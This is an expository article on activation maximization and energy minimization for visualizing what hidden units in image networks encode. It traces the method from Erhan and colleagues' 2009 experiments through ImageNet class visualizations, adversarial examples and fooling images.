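# Energy minimization for visualizing what hidden units in deep networks encode

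## Hidden units, preferred images and energy functions

Activation maximization is a method for studying what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. A researcher picks one element of an image-processing network, and a program searches for an image that maximizes the element's output. This synthesized image is called a preferred image of that element. In most versions, the search also favours images that look natural in some respect. A single number, the energy, combines the two aims. It falls as the output rises and as the image looks more natural.

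The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli, a term that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) apply to artificial networks in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another, but researchers studying an artificial network can inspect every connection in it and so compute how changing any one pixel would change the output.

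### Units and their weights

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases. The hidden units are those between the pixels and the network's final output, and the activation s(x) of a chosen unit is the number it produces for an image x. Some researchers take this number before the nonlinear function is applied, and others take it after. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues take it before in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), the Montreal report that named activation maximization.

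Most networks studied in this way are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch of the layer below. The layer applies each filter, a set of weights, at every position, which produces one map of activations per filter. Researchers usually train these networks on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used the 2012 edition, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

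In the first layer the weights multiply pixels directly. There is one weight for each pixel and colour, so the weights can be shown as a small colour picture. Among all patches of a given length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), the patch proportional to the weights produces the largest weighted sum. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network, are large enough to show recognizable patterns, at 11 by 11 pixels in red, green and blue. In networks trained on natural images, first-layer filters are often edge detectors.

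This does not work for second-layer units, because their weights multiply the outputs of first-layer filters, which have no colours of their own. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) draws such weights as a grid of grey squares, but a reader can make little of the drawing without knowing what each input looks like in pixels. The nonlinear function also makes the effect of one pixel on a second-layer unit depend on which first-layer units are active, and therefore on the rest of the image, so no single fixed picture can represent it.

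### What the most exciting photographs leave open

An alternative is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that excite the unit most. These are real images and easy to look at, but they are hard to interpret. If the photograph that excites a unit most shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch, and the photograph alone is not enough to tell which. Erhan and colleagues also noted that nobody knows how many photographs to keep for each unit, or how to work out what they have in common.

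Zeiler and Fergus found that the nine patches that most strongly activated one feature map in the fifth layer of their network appeared to have little in common. They traced the activations back to the pixels with a second network that runs the layers in reverse, and found that the feature map responded to grass in the background, not to the objects in front of it. They checked their tracings on other photographs by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the activation, which dropped sharply when the square covered the region they had traced it to. This test shows which part of a photograph the activation depends on, but not whether the colour, texture or shape of that part is responsible.

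The top nine photographs may also illustrate only one of several kinds of thing that excite the unit, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, and the most informative image may not be in the collection at all. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that if one keeps every photograph whose activation exceeds some threshold, most of those kept for a rare feature will lie just above it, and a small change in the threshold can substantially change which ones are kept. They support this with proofs and a two-dimensional simulation, so how much it matters for a large photograph collection is less certain.

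Synthesis offers another way to tell whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, argues that optimization separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. Photographs of birds often include branches. In an image that starts as random noise, a branch will appear only if adding it raises the activation or, importantly, if something else in the search favours branches.

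### The gradient of an activation with respect to the image

Networks learn by gradient descent. Training computes how an error would change with each weight and then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation, backpropagation, applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers. The same calculation can continue down to the pixels and give the derivative of s(x) with respect to every one of them. Here the weights stay at their trained values and the pixels change. One step of the search is

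x ← x + ε ∂s/∂x,

where ε is a small step size. The gradient ∂s/∂x has the same shape as the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it contains 150,528 numbers, and one backward pass through the network delivers them all. The search typically begins with random noise and stops once the activation has more or less ceased to rise.

For a first-layer unit with weights w, the gradient is w for every image. A second-layer unit has activation equal to the sum of vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), where wᵢ is the i-th first-layer filter, σ is the nonlinear function and vᵢ is the weight on that filter's output. Its gradient is the sum of vᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ. Each filter contributes in proportion to its weight and to the slope of σ at its current input, so a filter whose output has levelled off contributes nothing. Because this gradient changes with the image, it has to be recomputed at each step, and searches that start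 from different noise can end at different images.

Without constraints, this procedure goes wrong in two ways. First, a weighted sum of pixels has no maximum, since doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, so the search can keep raising the contrast forever. Erhan and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the image to a fixed length after every step. Second, in deeper networks, even with the length fixed, the search often settles on fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but looks meaningless to people. Later researchers therefore added a penalty, the regularizer R(x), on images with unwanted properties, such as extreme pixel values or abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

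### The energy and its density

Putting the activation and the penalty together gives

E(x) = −s(x) + λR(x).

The minus sign makes lower energies better, and the positive number λ sets how much a natural look matters relative to a high activation.

The term "energy function" comes from statistical physics by way of machine learning. In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006), an energy function assigns one number to each configuration of some variables, with small values for configurations that fit together well. Inference means finding the configuration with the lowest energy. The tutorial distinguishes this function from the loss function, which training minimizes. The search for a preferred image takes place after training, and only the pixels vary.

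LeCun and colleagues also give the standard way to turn energies into probabilities, the Gibbs distribution, in which the density of x is proportional to exp(−βE(x)). The constant β acts as an inverse temperature. With β = 1 the density splits into two factors:

exp(−E(x)) = exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)).

The first factor favours images that excite the unit. The second does not depend on the unit and, once normalized, is a probability distribution over images, a prior p(x). Every regularizer of this kind therefore implies an assumption about which images are common. Penalizing the squared length of the image, for example, amounts to assuming that images follow a Gaussian distribution around a uniform grey. This describes photographs poorly, and much of the later work is an attempt to find a better prior.

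Given such a density, one can minimize the energy to find the image at the density's peak, or draw random samples, which differ from one draw to the next. Gradient steps on the energy lead to a minimum, though possibly only a local one. Adding suitable random noise to these steps produces approximate samples. Neither method requires the density's normalizing constant, which is usually impossible to compute for images.

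The search for a hidden unit's preferred image predates its description as energy minimization. Erhan and colleagues (2009) posed it as maximizing the unit's activation over inputs of fixed norm and did not mention an energy for the image. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) wrote E(x) for a loss plus a weighted regularizer, but called the problem regularised regression. They used the phrase "regularized energy minimization" in a longer paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), which also covers activation maximization. In the same year, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues interpreted the earlier methods as energy-based models and sampled from them in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*.

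### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), and the unit computes s(x) = w·x with w = (3, 4). Let R(x) be half the squared length of x. Then

E(x) = −3x₁ − 4x₂ + (λ/2)(x₁² + x₂²).

Setting the gradient −w + λx to zero gives x = w/λ. For λ = 1, the minimum is at (3, 4), where the activation is 25, the penalty is 12.5 and the energy is −12.5. Gradient descent from (0, 0) with a step size of one half moves to (1.5, 2), then to (2.25, 3), halving the remaining distance to the minimum at each step.

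If we replace the penalty with a fixed length of 1, the best point is w divided by its length, (0.6, 0.8), with activation 5. The penalty gives the same point when λ = 5. For a linear unit, both constraints therefore produce an image with the pattern of the weights, and only the contrast differs.

For λ = 1, completing the square turns exp(−E(x)) into a constant times exp(−½|x − w|²). This is a Gaussian centred on the energy minimum, (3, 4), with variance 1 in each direction. The activations of its samples average 25 with a standard deviation of 5. Without the penalty there would be no density to sample from, because the integral of exp(w·x) is infinite.

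The constant β can enter in two places. In the Gibbs distribution it multiplies the whole energy, so raising it shrinks the Gaussian towards the point (3, 4). Zhou and colleagues use a density proportional to p(x) exp(βs(x)), where β multiplies only the activation. In the example, this moves the centre to (3β, 4β) without changing the spread. They show that, of all distributions with a given average activation, this density is closest to the prior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

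### Two questions about a preferred image

The content of the picture can come from the prior as well as the unit. In the example, the prior was centred on (0, 0) and contributed nothing visible. If it instead favours images near (10, 0), with R(x) equal to half the squared distance from that point, the minimum is (10, 0) + w/λ, which is (10.3, 0.4) when λ = 10. A different unit, with weights (3, −4), would give (10.3, −0.4). The two pictures are nearly the same even though the units have opposite weights on the second pixel. Both pictures produce activations of about 30, most of which the point (10, 0) would produce on its own, so a high activation doesn't prove that the picture shows what the unit encodes. With weak priors, the complaint is instead that the image comes entirely from the unit and is unrecognizable. *Feature Visualization* describes the choice as a spectrum and concedes that,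 with the most photorealistic methods, it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the prior.

The other question is whether to show the single best image or a sample of good ones. A single image can mislead even when all of its content comes from the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports a unit whose preferred image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the search produced several images at once and rewarded differences among them, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon of similar colour and texture.

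Samples also have a weakness, which the two-pixel example is too small to show. If the example's Gaussian had 150,528 dimensions, a typical sample would lie about 388 units from the centre, and no sample would come near it. Zhou and colleagues list this kind of "typical set mismatch" among the faults of activation maximization, since the image at the peak is unlike the images that the distribution produces. With so crude a prior, however, the peak is more useful to look at, because it shows the pattern w cleanly, whereas a typical sample shows the same pattern buried in static. Whether samples are worth showing therefore depends on how good the prior is, and a better prior can also supply more of the picture.

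## The Montreal experiments of 2009

Erhan and colleagues produced both the single best image and the sample for the same hidden units. They published the work in June 2009 as Technical Report 1341 of the Université de Montréal's computer science department. Researchers had been using the gradient calculation behind activation maximization to find inputs for small networks since 1986, and computational neuroscientists had already worked out optimal images for model visual cells. Erhan and colleagues believed that activation maximization was new, and for deep networks it may well have been.

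### Earlier searches for inputs

Given any two of a network's input, weights and output, one can solve for the third. Running the network forward gives the output, and ordinary training gives the weights. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, introduced a way to find the input, which later became known as inversion. Williams kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent on the input x to minimize the energy E(x) = |f(x) − y|², the squared error between the network's output f(x) and the required output y. This energy includes no penalty on unnatural inputs.

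Williams tried the method on a much smaller version of NETtalk, a network that reads text aloud by choosing a sound for each letter. The small network took three letters at a time as input and had a vocabulary of seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. Williams ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. He first set the unit for every possible letter to 0.1, typically took 50 gradient steps for each sound, and read off the letter with the highest value in each position. He used the result for each sound as the starting point for the next. After the first two sounds of "was", the search had reached "wos", because "won" has the same vowel sound. Adding the final consonant then changed the o to an a.

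Williams noted that inversion problems generally have many solutions, so the best a search can do is find one that is close, in some sense, to its starting point. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, also reported that the result depends on where the search starts. They recommended using inversion to examine trained networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi later traced the idea of visualizing a network through synthesized inputs back at least to Linden's work.

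Linden and Kindermann also experimented with handwritten digits. According to *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024), their digit networks classified unfamiliar digits well but often failed to reject random patterns. In a 1992 Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden recalled that inversion easily produced counterexamples near the boundaries between classes, which a person could label and add to the training set. All this work specified the network's output, whereas activation maximization maximizes the value of one unit anywhere in the network and leaves the others free.

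The neuroscientific precursor is a 2006 paper by Berkes and Wiskott on model visual cells whose response is a quadratic function of the pixels. They looked for the image of fixed length that excites such a cell most, and for its invariances, the changes to that image that barely lower the response. A small example shows why the invariances matter. Take a unit with activation

s(x) = (a·x)² + (b·x)²,

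where a and b are two striped patterns of length 1, perpendicular to each other as vectors, with the stripes of b shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Among images of length 1, every mixture a cos θ + b sin θ gives the maximum activation, 1. The best images therefore form a ring, and going around it slides the stripes sideways. Neuroscientists use units of this form to model complex cells, which respond to stripes of a given orientation and width wherever exactly the stripes fall. A search for one best image would show the stripes in a single, arbitrary position.

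### Maximizing a unit's summed input

Erhan and colleagues posed the problem for a chosen hidden unit as

x* = arg max s(x), over images with |x| = ρ,

where s(x) is the unit's summed input plus its bias and ρ is a fixed length. For a first-layer unit, s(x) = w·x + b, and w·x equals |w| |x| times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With the length fixed, only the angle can change, and the best angle is zero. The solution is

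x* = ρw/|w|,

with activation ρ|w| + b. It is the unit's own filter at a standard contrast.

Deeper units have no such formula, so the search takes gradient steps. The two-pixel unit with weights (3, 4), no bias and an image length of 1 illustrates the process. Starting at (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling to length 1 gives (0.96, 0.29), with activation 4.04. Another step and rescaling give (0.88, 0.48), with activation 4.56. Further steps bring the image closer to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5 and a step followed by rescaling leaves the image unchanged.

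The researchers started each search from an image whose pixels were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and they fixed the image's norm at the average norm of the training images. One step size worked best for all units in a layer, so they did not have to tune it for each unit. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit and kept the image that activated the unit most. If the starts had led to different images, they could also have averaged the images or shown them all.

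The Montreal researchers tried forcing the pixels of the digit images to stay between 0 and 1, as in real digits, but this gave worse pictures. They argued that the result is more like a filter than an input and need not be a possible photograph or digit, so their figures show negative values as black, zero as grey and positive values as white.

As a prior, the fixed length makes every image of that length equally likely, whether it shows a digit or static, so it can add almost nothing recognizable to the picture. Any stroke or corner that appears comes from the unit or is left over from the random start, and the restarts were a check for such leftovers.

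### The two kinds of network

Training deep networks had only recently become practical. Erhan and colleagues date the breakthrough to 2006, when Hinton and co-workers showed that one could first train the layers one at a time without labels. The Montreal group used two families of networks whose training starts this way.

A deep belief net is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. In the basic version every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and an energy function gives a number to each joint setting:

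E(x, h) = −b·x − Σᵢ hᵢ(wᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Here x holds the visible units, h holds the hidden units, wᵢ and cᵢ are the weights and bias of hidden unit i, and b holds the visible biases. Switching hidden unit i on lowers the energy by wᵢ·x + cᵢ, the same summed input that activation maximization raises. The preferred image of a first-layer unit in this network is therefore the one for which switching the unit on lowers the energy most. Under the Gibbs distribution, unit i is on with probability σ(wᵢ·x + cᵢ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) is the sigmoid function. The researchers stacked up to three machines, fixing the weights of each after training and then training the next on its hidden layer. The finished stack can also generate new images.

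The other network was a stacked denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In the denoising version, the encoder receives a damaged copy and the network learns to restore the original. The Montreal group damaged each image by choosing a random subset of pixels and setting each to 0 or 1 with equal probability. They again trained one layer at a time, each on the codes of the layer below. This network has no procedure for generating images, and Erhan and colleagues wanted a visualization method that would work for it too. Activation maximization works here because it needs only the gradient.

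They trained both kinds of network on two image collections. The first contained 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending digits from the MNIST collection. The second contained 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from natural images. The patches came already whitened, which means that the strength of coarse and fine detail had been evened out. The published pictures for the digits come from networks that had not yet been trained on labels, because one cannot sample from a deep belief net after such training. The researchers reported similar observations for networks with supervised training.

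### Sampling with one unit held at 1

Erhan and colleagues introduced a second method alongside activation maximization, which holds one hidden unit of a deep belief net at 1 while the network generates images. For a second-layer unit, the program alternately resamples the first layer given the second and the second given the first, keeping the chosen unit on. Every 100 rounds, it passes the state down to the pixels to produce an image. Either the set of samples or their average can represent the unit.

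Bayes' rule shows how this relates to the energy of a preferred image. Writing h = 1 for "the unit is on",

p(x | h = 1) ∝ p(h = 1 | x) p(x) = σ(s(x)) p(x).

This density is exp(s(x)) p(x) with σ(s(x)) in place of exp(s(x)). Its energy is −ln σ(s(x)) − ln p(x), and the prior p(x) is what the network has learned about its training images. Clamped sampling thus combined a learned prior with random samples at the very start, and later researchers returned to this approach with far better models of images.

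Turning the rule around gives the link to activation maximization:

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) p(h = 1) / p(x).

Since σ rises with s, the image with the highest activation has the highest ratio p(x | h = 1)/p(x). Erhan and colleagues considered the extreme case in which all images generated with the unit on are the same image, x⁺. The samples then average to x⁺, and x⁺ also maximizes the activation because the ratio is zero for every other image. They add that the two methods should still give very similar pictures if p(x | h = 1) is just much more concentrated around x⁺ than p(x) is.

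The average sample stops resembling the maximizer when the samples vary a lot. If the samples fall into two groups, their average may lie between the groups and resemble neither. The two can also differ when there is a single group, because only the maximizer divides by p(x). Suppose the prior is a Gaussian around (10, 0) with variance 1 in each direction, and the unit has weights (3, 4) and a bias so negative that it is almost always off. In that range σ(s) is close to exp(s), and the samples centre on (13, 4). The maximizer of the same length is (8.2, 10.9). The average sample consists mostly of what all images under this prior have in common, while the maximizer is proportional to the weights.

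A deep belief net cannot compute p(h = 1 | x) exactly for units above the first layer, and the ordinary forward pass only approximates it. The sampler's chain may also stay near one kind of image for a long time and miss the others.

The pictures differed much as the ratio suggests. Samples for the digit network looked like digits, and their average looked like one digit or two superimposed. Maximizers looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might represent the unit more accurately, since a whole digit also reflects all the other units that helped generate it. They regarded the methods as complementary. A viewer has to infer the shared feature from samples, or work out from a maximizer which examples would fit the feature.

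### Adding up the filters of earlier layers

Lee and colleagues had published a simpler method in 2008. They visualized a second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it, each multiplied by its connection weight. For a deep belief net with sparse activations, trained on natural images, the sums looked like corner detectors. A year later they extended the method to the third layer. The method is fast, but it ignores the nonlinear function between the layers, and the user has to choose how many filters to include. Leaving out the weaker connections can produce a misleading picture. Erhan and colleagues used 100 filters, a choice they admitted was subjective.

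The sum is closely related to the gradient of a second-layer unit, which adds up the same filters wᵢ, each multiplied by its connection weight vᵢ and by the slope of the sigmoid at its current input. For a grey image, x = 0, every slope is ¼, so the gradient is one quarter of the sum of vᵢwᵢ. Dropping the terms with small vᵢ gives Lee and colleagues' picture. Activation maximization would therefore produce the same picture, apart from its contrast, in a single step from grey if it used only the strongest connections.

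Further steps of activation maximization can lead away from the weighted sum. When a filter's input reaches 4, the slope of its sigmoid is about 0.018, a fourteenth of its value at zero. The approximation holds while the first-layer units are far from saturation and gets worse as some saturate and others do not. For second-layer units of the digit network, the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of the features that activation maximization found, and the maximizers were sharper.

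### Did every unit have one best image?

Erhan and colleagues were most surprised by how little the starting point mattered. Most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same picture, and the final activations were similar. They had expected the activation of a third-layer unit to have many separate peaks, because it is a complicated function of the pixels. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or, at least for digits and small patches, these functions tend to have one dominant maximum. In the second case, a picture of that maximum characterizes the unit well.

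They also tested whether each image was specific to its unit. They fed every unit's preferred image back into the network and recorded how strongly it activated each of the other units. After adjusting for units that respond to many patterns, they found that the images mostly activated the units they were made for. This rules out that the search had found a general-purpose pattern that activates the whole layer.

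The evidence for a single maximum is weaker. If one start in ten would lead to a second peak, nine starts would all miss it with a probability of 39 percent. The searches also all began in one small region of the possible images, because images with pixels drawn independently between 0 and 1 share a large component of uniform brightness. The angle between two such images is about 41 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space of that size are nearly perpendicular.

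The agreement may also have a simple explanation. A linear function has exactly one maximum among images of fixed length, and a second-layer unit is nearly linear as long as the sigmoids below it stay near the middle of their range. Erhan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Activation maximization produced sharper pictures, which suggests that the nonlinear functions mattered to some extent, although the weighted sums also left out many filters.

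The Montreal researchers thought some units in the patch networks resembled complex cells, which is hard to reconcile with a single maximum. If a unit's response doesn't depend on the exact position of stripes, a whole ring of images maximizes it, and restarts should end at different points on the ring.

The pictures were still informative about what the layers had learned. Third-layer units of the digit networks produced complex shapes, some of which resembled digits. Corners appeared in the second and third layers of the patch autoencoder. The deep belief net for patches had edge-like patterns and gratings in its second layer, but its first-layer filters lacked the clean edge-like patterns that the autoencoder had learned. A researcher looking only at the first layer might have dismissed the network as a poor model of images.

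### Larger patches and judging by eye

The method failed when the researchers enlarged the natural image patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels, as runs from different starting points no longer converged on one image. Clamped sampling also failed, because with a unit held at 1, the samples fell into many different groups and their average was not visually interpretable.

Erhan and colleagues suspected that both methods had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple to model. Larger patches could contain a greater variety of things. The number of pixels alone cannot explain the failure, since a 20 by 20 patch has 400 and the digit images, for which the method worked, had 784. The researchers doubted that one simple picture could still represent a high-layer unit as images became larger and more complex, but hoped that convolutional networks would help.

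The Montreal researchers had no objective measure for comparing the three methods. They preferred activation maximization because its pictures looked sharper and more interesting. Comparing activations would have favoured that method, which maximizes them by design, and a measure of realism would have favoured the samples, which came from a model of the training images. The report includes no experiment on whether a picture helps someone predict what the unit will do.

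### Invariances, faces and cats

In a 2010 follow-up report on invariances, Erhan, Courville and Bengio addressed the limits of using a single image to represent a unit. *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, the abstract of a talk from Erhan's doctoral years, describes tools, then still in progress, for visualizing the "invariance manifold" of a unit in an upper layer, which is a surface in the space of images along which the unit's response stays high. Erhan considered the results interpretable and used them to compare ways of pre-training the lower layers without labels.

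At Stanford, Le and colleagues extended Berkes and Wiskott's approach in the same year. Their procedure, which Stanford's *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* sets out, begins with the best image x⁺ of length 1. It then looks for a perpendicular direction w of length 1 in which the activation falls most slowly, and moves along

φ(t) = x⁺ cos t + w sin t.

The images along this path all have the same norm. The program turns them into a short video, which ends in each direction when the activation drops below a chosen fraction of its maximum.

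At x⁺ the activation has no slope along the sphere of images of length 1, so what distinguishes one direction from another is curvature. Along w it is

wᵀHw − x⁺·∇s(x⁺),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of s at x⁺. For a linear unit H is zero and every direction has the same curvature, so no direction is more invariant than another. For the unit (a·x)² + (b·x)² with x⁺ = a, the curvature is 0 towards b and −2 in any direction perpendicular to both patterns. Moving towards b slides the stripes and leaves the activation at 1 all the way. Moving in one of the other directions halves it after 45 degrees. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* places such videos beside the best image to show what the image alone leaves out.

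In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus objected that activation maximization needs careful initialization. The Montreal group had found the opposite on small images, but the failure at 20 by 20 pixels agrees with the objection. Zeiler and Fergus also argued that the invariances of units in higher layers are too complex for a quadratic approximation around one image.

Later evidence counted further against the idea of a single dominant maximum. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) examined VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers of weights, and found substantial invariances even in its low and intermediate layers. Some units tolerated small local distortions of a specific shape. Others responded to a repeating texture regardless of where its pattern began, as with the ring of striped images. The paper concludes that earlier methods had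 underestimated the variety of images that excite even fairly low-level units.

Researchers meanwhile applied activation maximization to larger networks. In 2012 Le and colleagues optimized images for two units in a deep autoencoder trained without labels, one that responded to faces and another that responded to cats. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) identifies their method as the one from the Montreal report, and applies the same kind of search to networks trained on labelled photographs.

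## Class images and fooling images from ImageNet classifiers

In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman at Oxford ran the Montreal search on a much larger network. For *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Its last layer has one unit per class, whose activation is the class score. Because they trained the network with labels, they already knew which unit to study for each class. Le and colleagues had trained their network without labels, so they needed a separate set of annotated images to find the unit for each class.

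### A class score and a penalty on length

The Oxford group minimized

E(x) = −sᵢ(x) + λ|x|²,

where sᵢ is the score of class i. They trained the network on images centred at zero, so x = 0 stands for the average training photograph. The search started there, and they added the average back to the finished image. With this penalty, a gradient step of size ε becomes

x ← (1 − 2ελ)x + ε ∂sᵢ/∂x.

Each step fades the image slightly towards the average and adds the gradient of the score.

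The resulting images contain parts of objects in the class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, identify dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and note that the ears appear throughout the image. The penalty on squared length does not favor arranging these parts into a whole object, because shuffling an image's pixels into static leaves the penalty unchanged.

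### Raw score or probability

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw class score rather than Pᵢ, the network's confidence in the class, because Pᵢ can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Suppose there are two classes, both with a score of 5. If the other class's score falls to −4.2, the chosen class's probability rises from 50 to 99.99 percent, even though its own score is still 5.

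The gradient shows how the search exploits this. The logarithm of the probability is sᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Writing ∂ for the derivative with respect to the image,

∂ ln Pᵢ = ∂sᵢ − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∂sⱼ.

Since ∂Pᵢ = Pᵢ ∂ ln Pᵢ, the gradient of the probability itself is

∂Pᵢ = Pᵢ (∂sᵢ − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∂sⱼ).

The sum in the bracket is the average of the class gradients, weighted by each class's current probability. Subtracting it lowers the scores of whichever other classes are most probable at that moment.

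The factor Pᵢ in front causes a separate problem by shrinking the step when the class is improbable. If all 1,000 classes start out about equally probable, Pᵢ is 0.001 and the step is a thousand times smaller. Taking the logarithm removes this factor, but the search still almost stops when the probability is close to 1. At a probability of 0.9999, the bracket is only 0.0001 times the difference between the class's own gradient and the average gradient of its rivals. Maximizing the raw score instead of the probability or its logarithm avoids both problems.

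The Oxford group also tried maximizing the probability and found the results "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reasoning about rival classes. The small factor could also explain the results, because it shrinks the class gradient but not the penalty gradient, and the penalty could then hold the image close to the average photograph. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability would have helped separate the two explanations, but they report no such test.

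Maximizing the probability also has an advantage over maximizing the raw score. Nguyen and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that an image with a high raw score for one class can have an even higher score for another. For example, maximizing the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit too, since the two antelopes look alike. The researchers therefore favour the softmax or its logarithm for showing what is unique to a unit, and extend the idea to hidden units by taking the softmax across their layer. The raw score is better for finding what excites a unit, whether or not it also excites other units.

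### Single units and random directions

These methods assume that a single unit is worth visualizing on its own. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Dumitru Erhan, the first author of the Montreal report, questioned this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They wrote the activations of a whole layer as a vector φ(x) and looked for the held-out images that maximized one entry, the activation of a single unit. They then looked for the images that maximized φ(x)·v for a random direction v, which gives a random mixture of all the units' activations.

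Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for single units with those for random directions in the space of activations, using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. In the digit network, for example, the top images for one unit were digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in its individual units.

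They judged the resemblance by eye, which is a lenient test. If a layer gives similar images similar activations, the images that score highest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. Similar top images therefore don't prove that a unit is special, though units may still differ from random directions in some other way. Activation maximization works for both units and random directions, because the gradient of φ(x)·v is a weighted sum of the units' gradients.

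### Adversarial examples

The same paper introduced adversarial examples, photographs with a change so slight that people barely notice it but that makes the network misclassify them. For a photograph x and a wrong class, the researchers searched for a change r that minimized

c|r| + loss(x + r),

where the loss is low when the network assigns the wrong class, and then looked for the smallest c > 0 at which the search still produced that class. The search also kept every pixel value between 0 and 1. This is an energy of the familiar kind, with a penalty on the distance from a particular photograph instead of from grey.

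"Intriguing properties of neural networks" showed randomly chosen photographs of various things, each altered so that AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. The altered images look entirely natural only because they started out as photographs. They are an extreme case of pictures whose content comes from the prior, so that content doesn't show what the ostrich unit responds to.

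Random noise has far less effect than adversarial changes. Digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still labeled correctly 51 percent of the time, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial changes can also cause errors in networks they weren't made for. Those made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3 percent errors in a network with two layers of 100, compared with 5 percent for random noise more than four times as strong.

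### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognizable pictures, but they got images in which people see nothing recognizable and which a network classifies with near certainty. They studied AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, a smaller network trained on handwritten digits.

The main method for producing fooling images was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It keeps the best image so far for every class. In each round it copies one of these images at random, mutates the copy and runs it through the network. If the copy gets a higher confidence for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that class's image. A mutated copy of one class's best image can therefore become the best for another class.

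The researchers encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts as random noise and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, evolution changes a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sines and Gaussians. This encoding produces symmetry and repetition. It can also produce recognizable pictures, as users of the website Picbreeder had shown by repeatedly choosing the images they liked.

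With either encoding, images that did not look like digits fooled LeNet with a median confidence of 99.99 percent within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59 percent, though 45 classes had images above 99 percent. With the indirect encoding, the median confidence after 5,000 generations was similar to the median for photographs that the network labels correctly.

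| Images given to AlexNet | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 validation photographs | 60.3% |
| Photographs it classified correctly | 86.7% |
| Photographs it classified wrongly | 33.7% |
| Evolved images, direct encoding | 21.59% |
| Evolved images, indirect encoding | 88.11% |

Finally, the researchers used gradient ascent on the softmax probability, starting from the average photograph plus a little noise. This produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99 percent confidence, so the direct encoding scored low more because its search was weak than because the network was hard to fool. A penalty on squared length made the images more recognizable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6 percent. When the researchers combined it with stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99 percent. Some loss of confidence is expected, since the energy trades confidence against a natural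 look.

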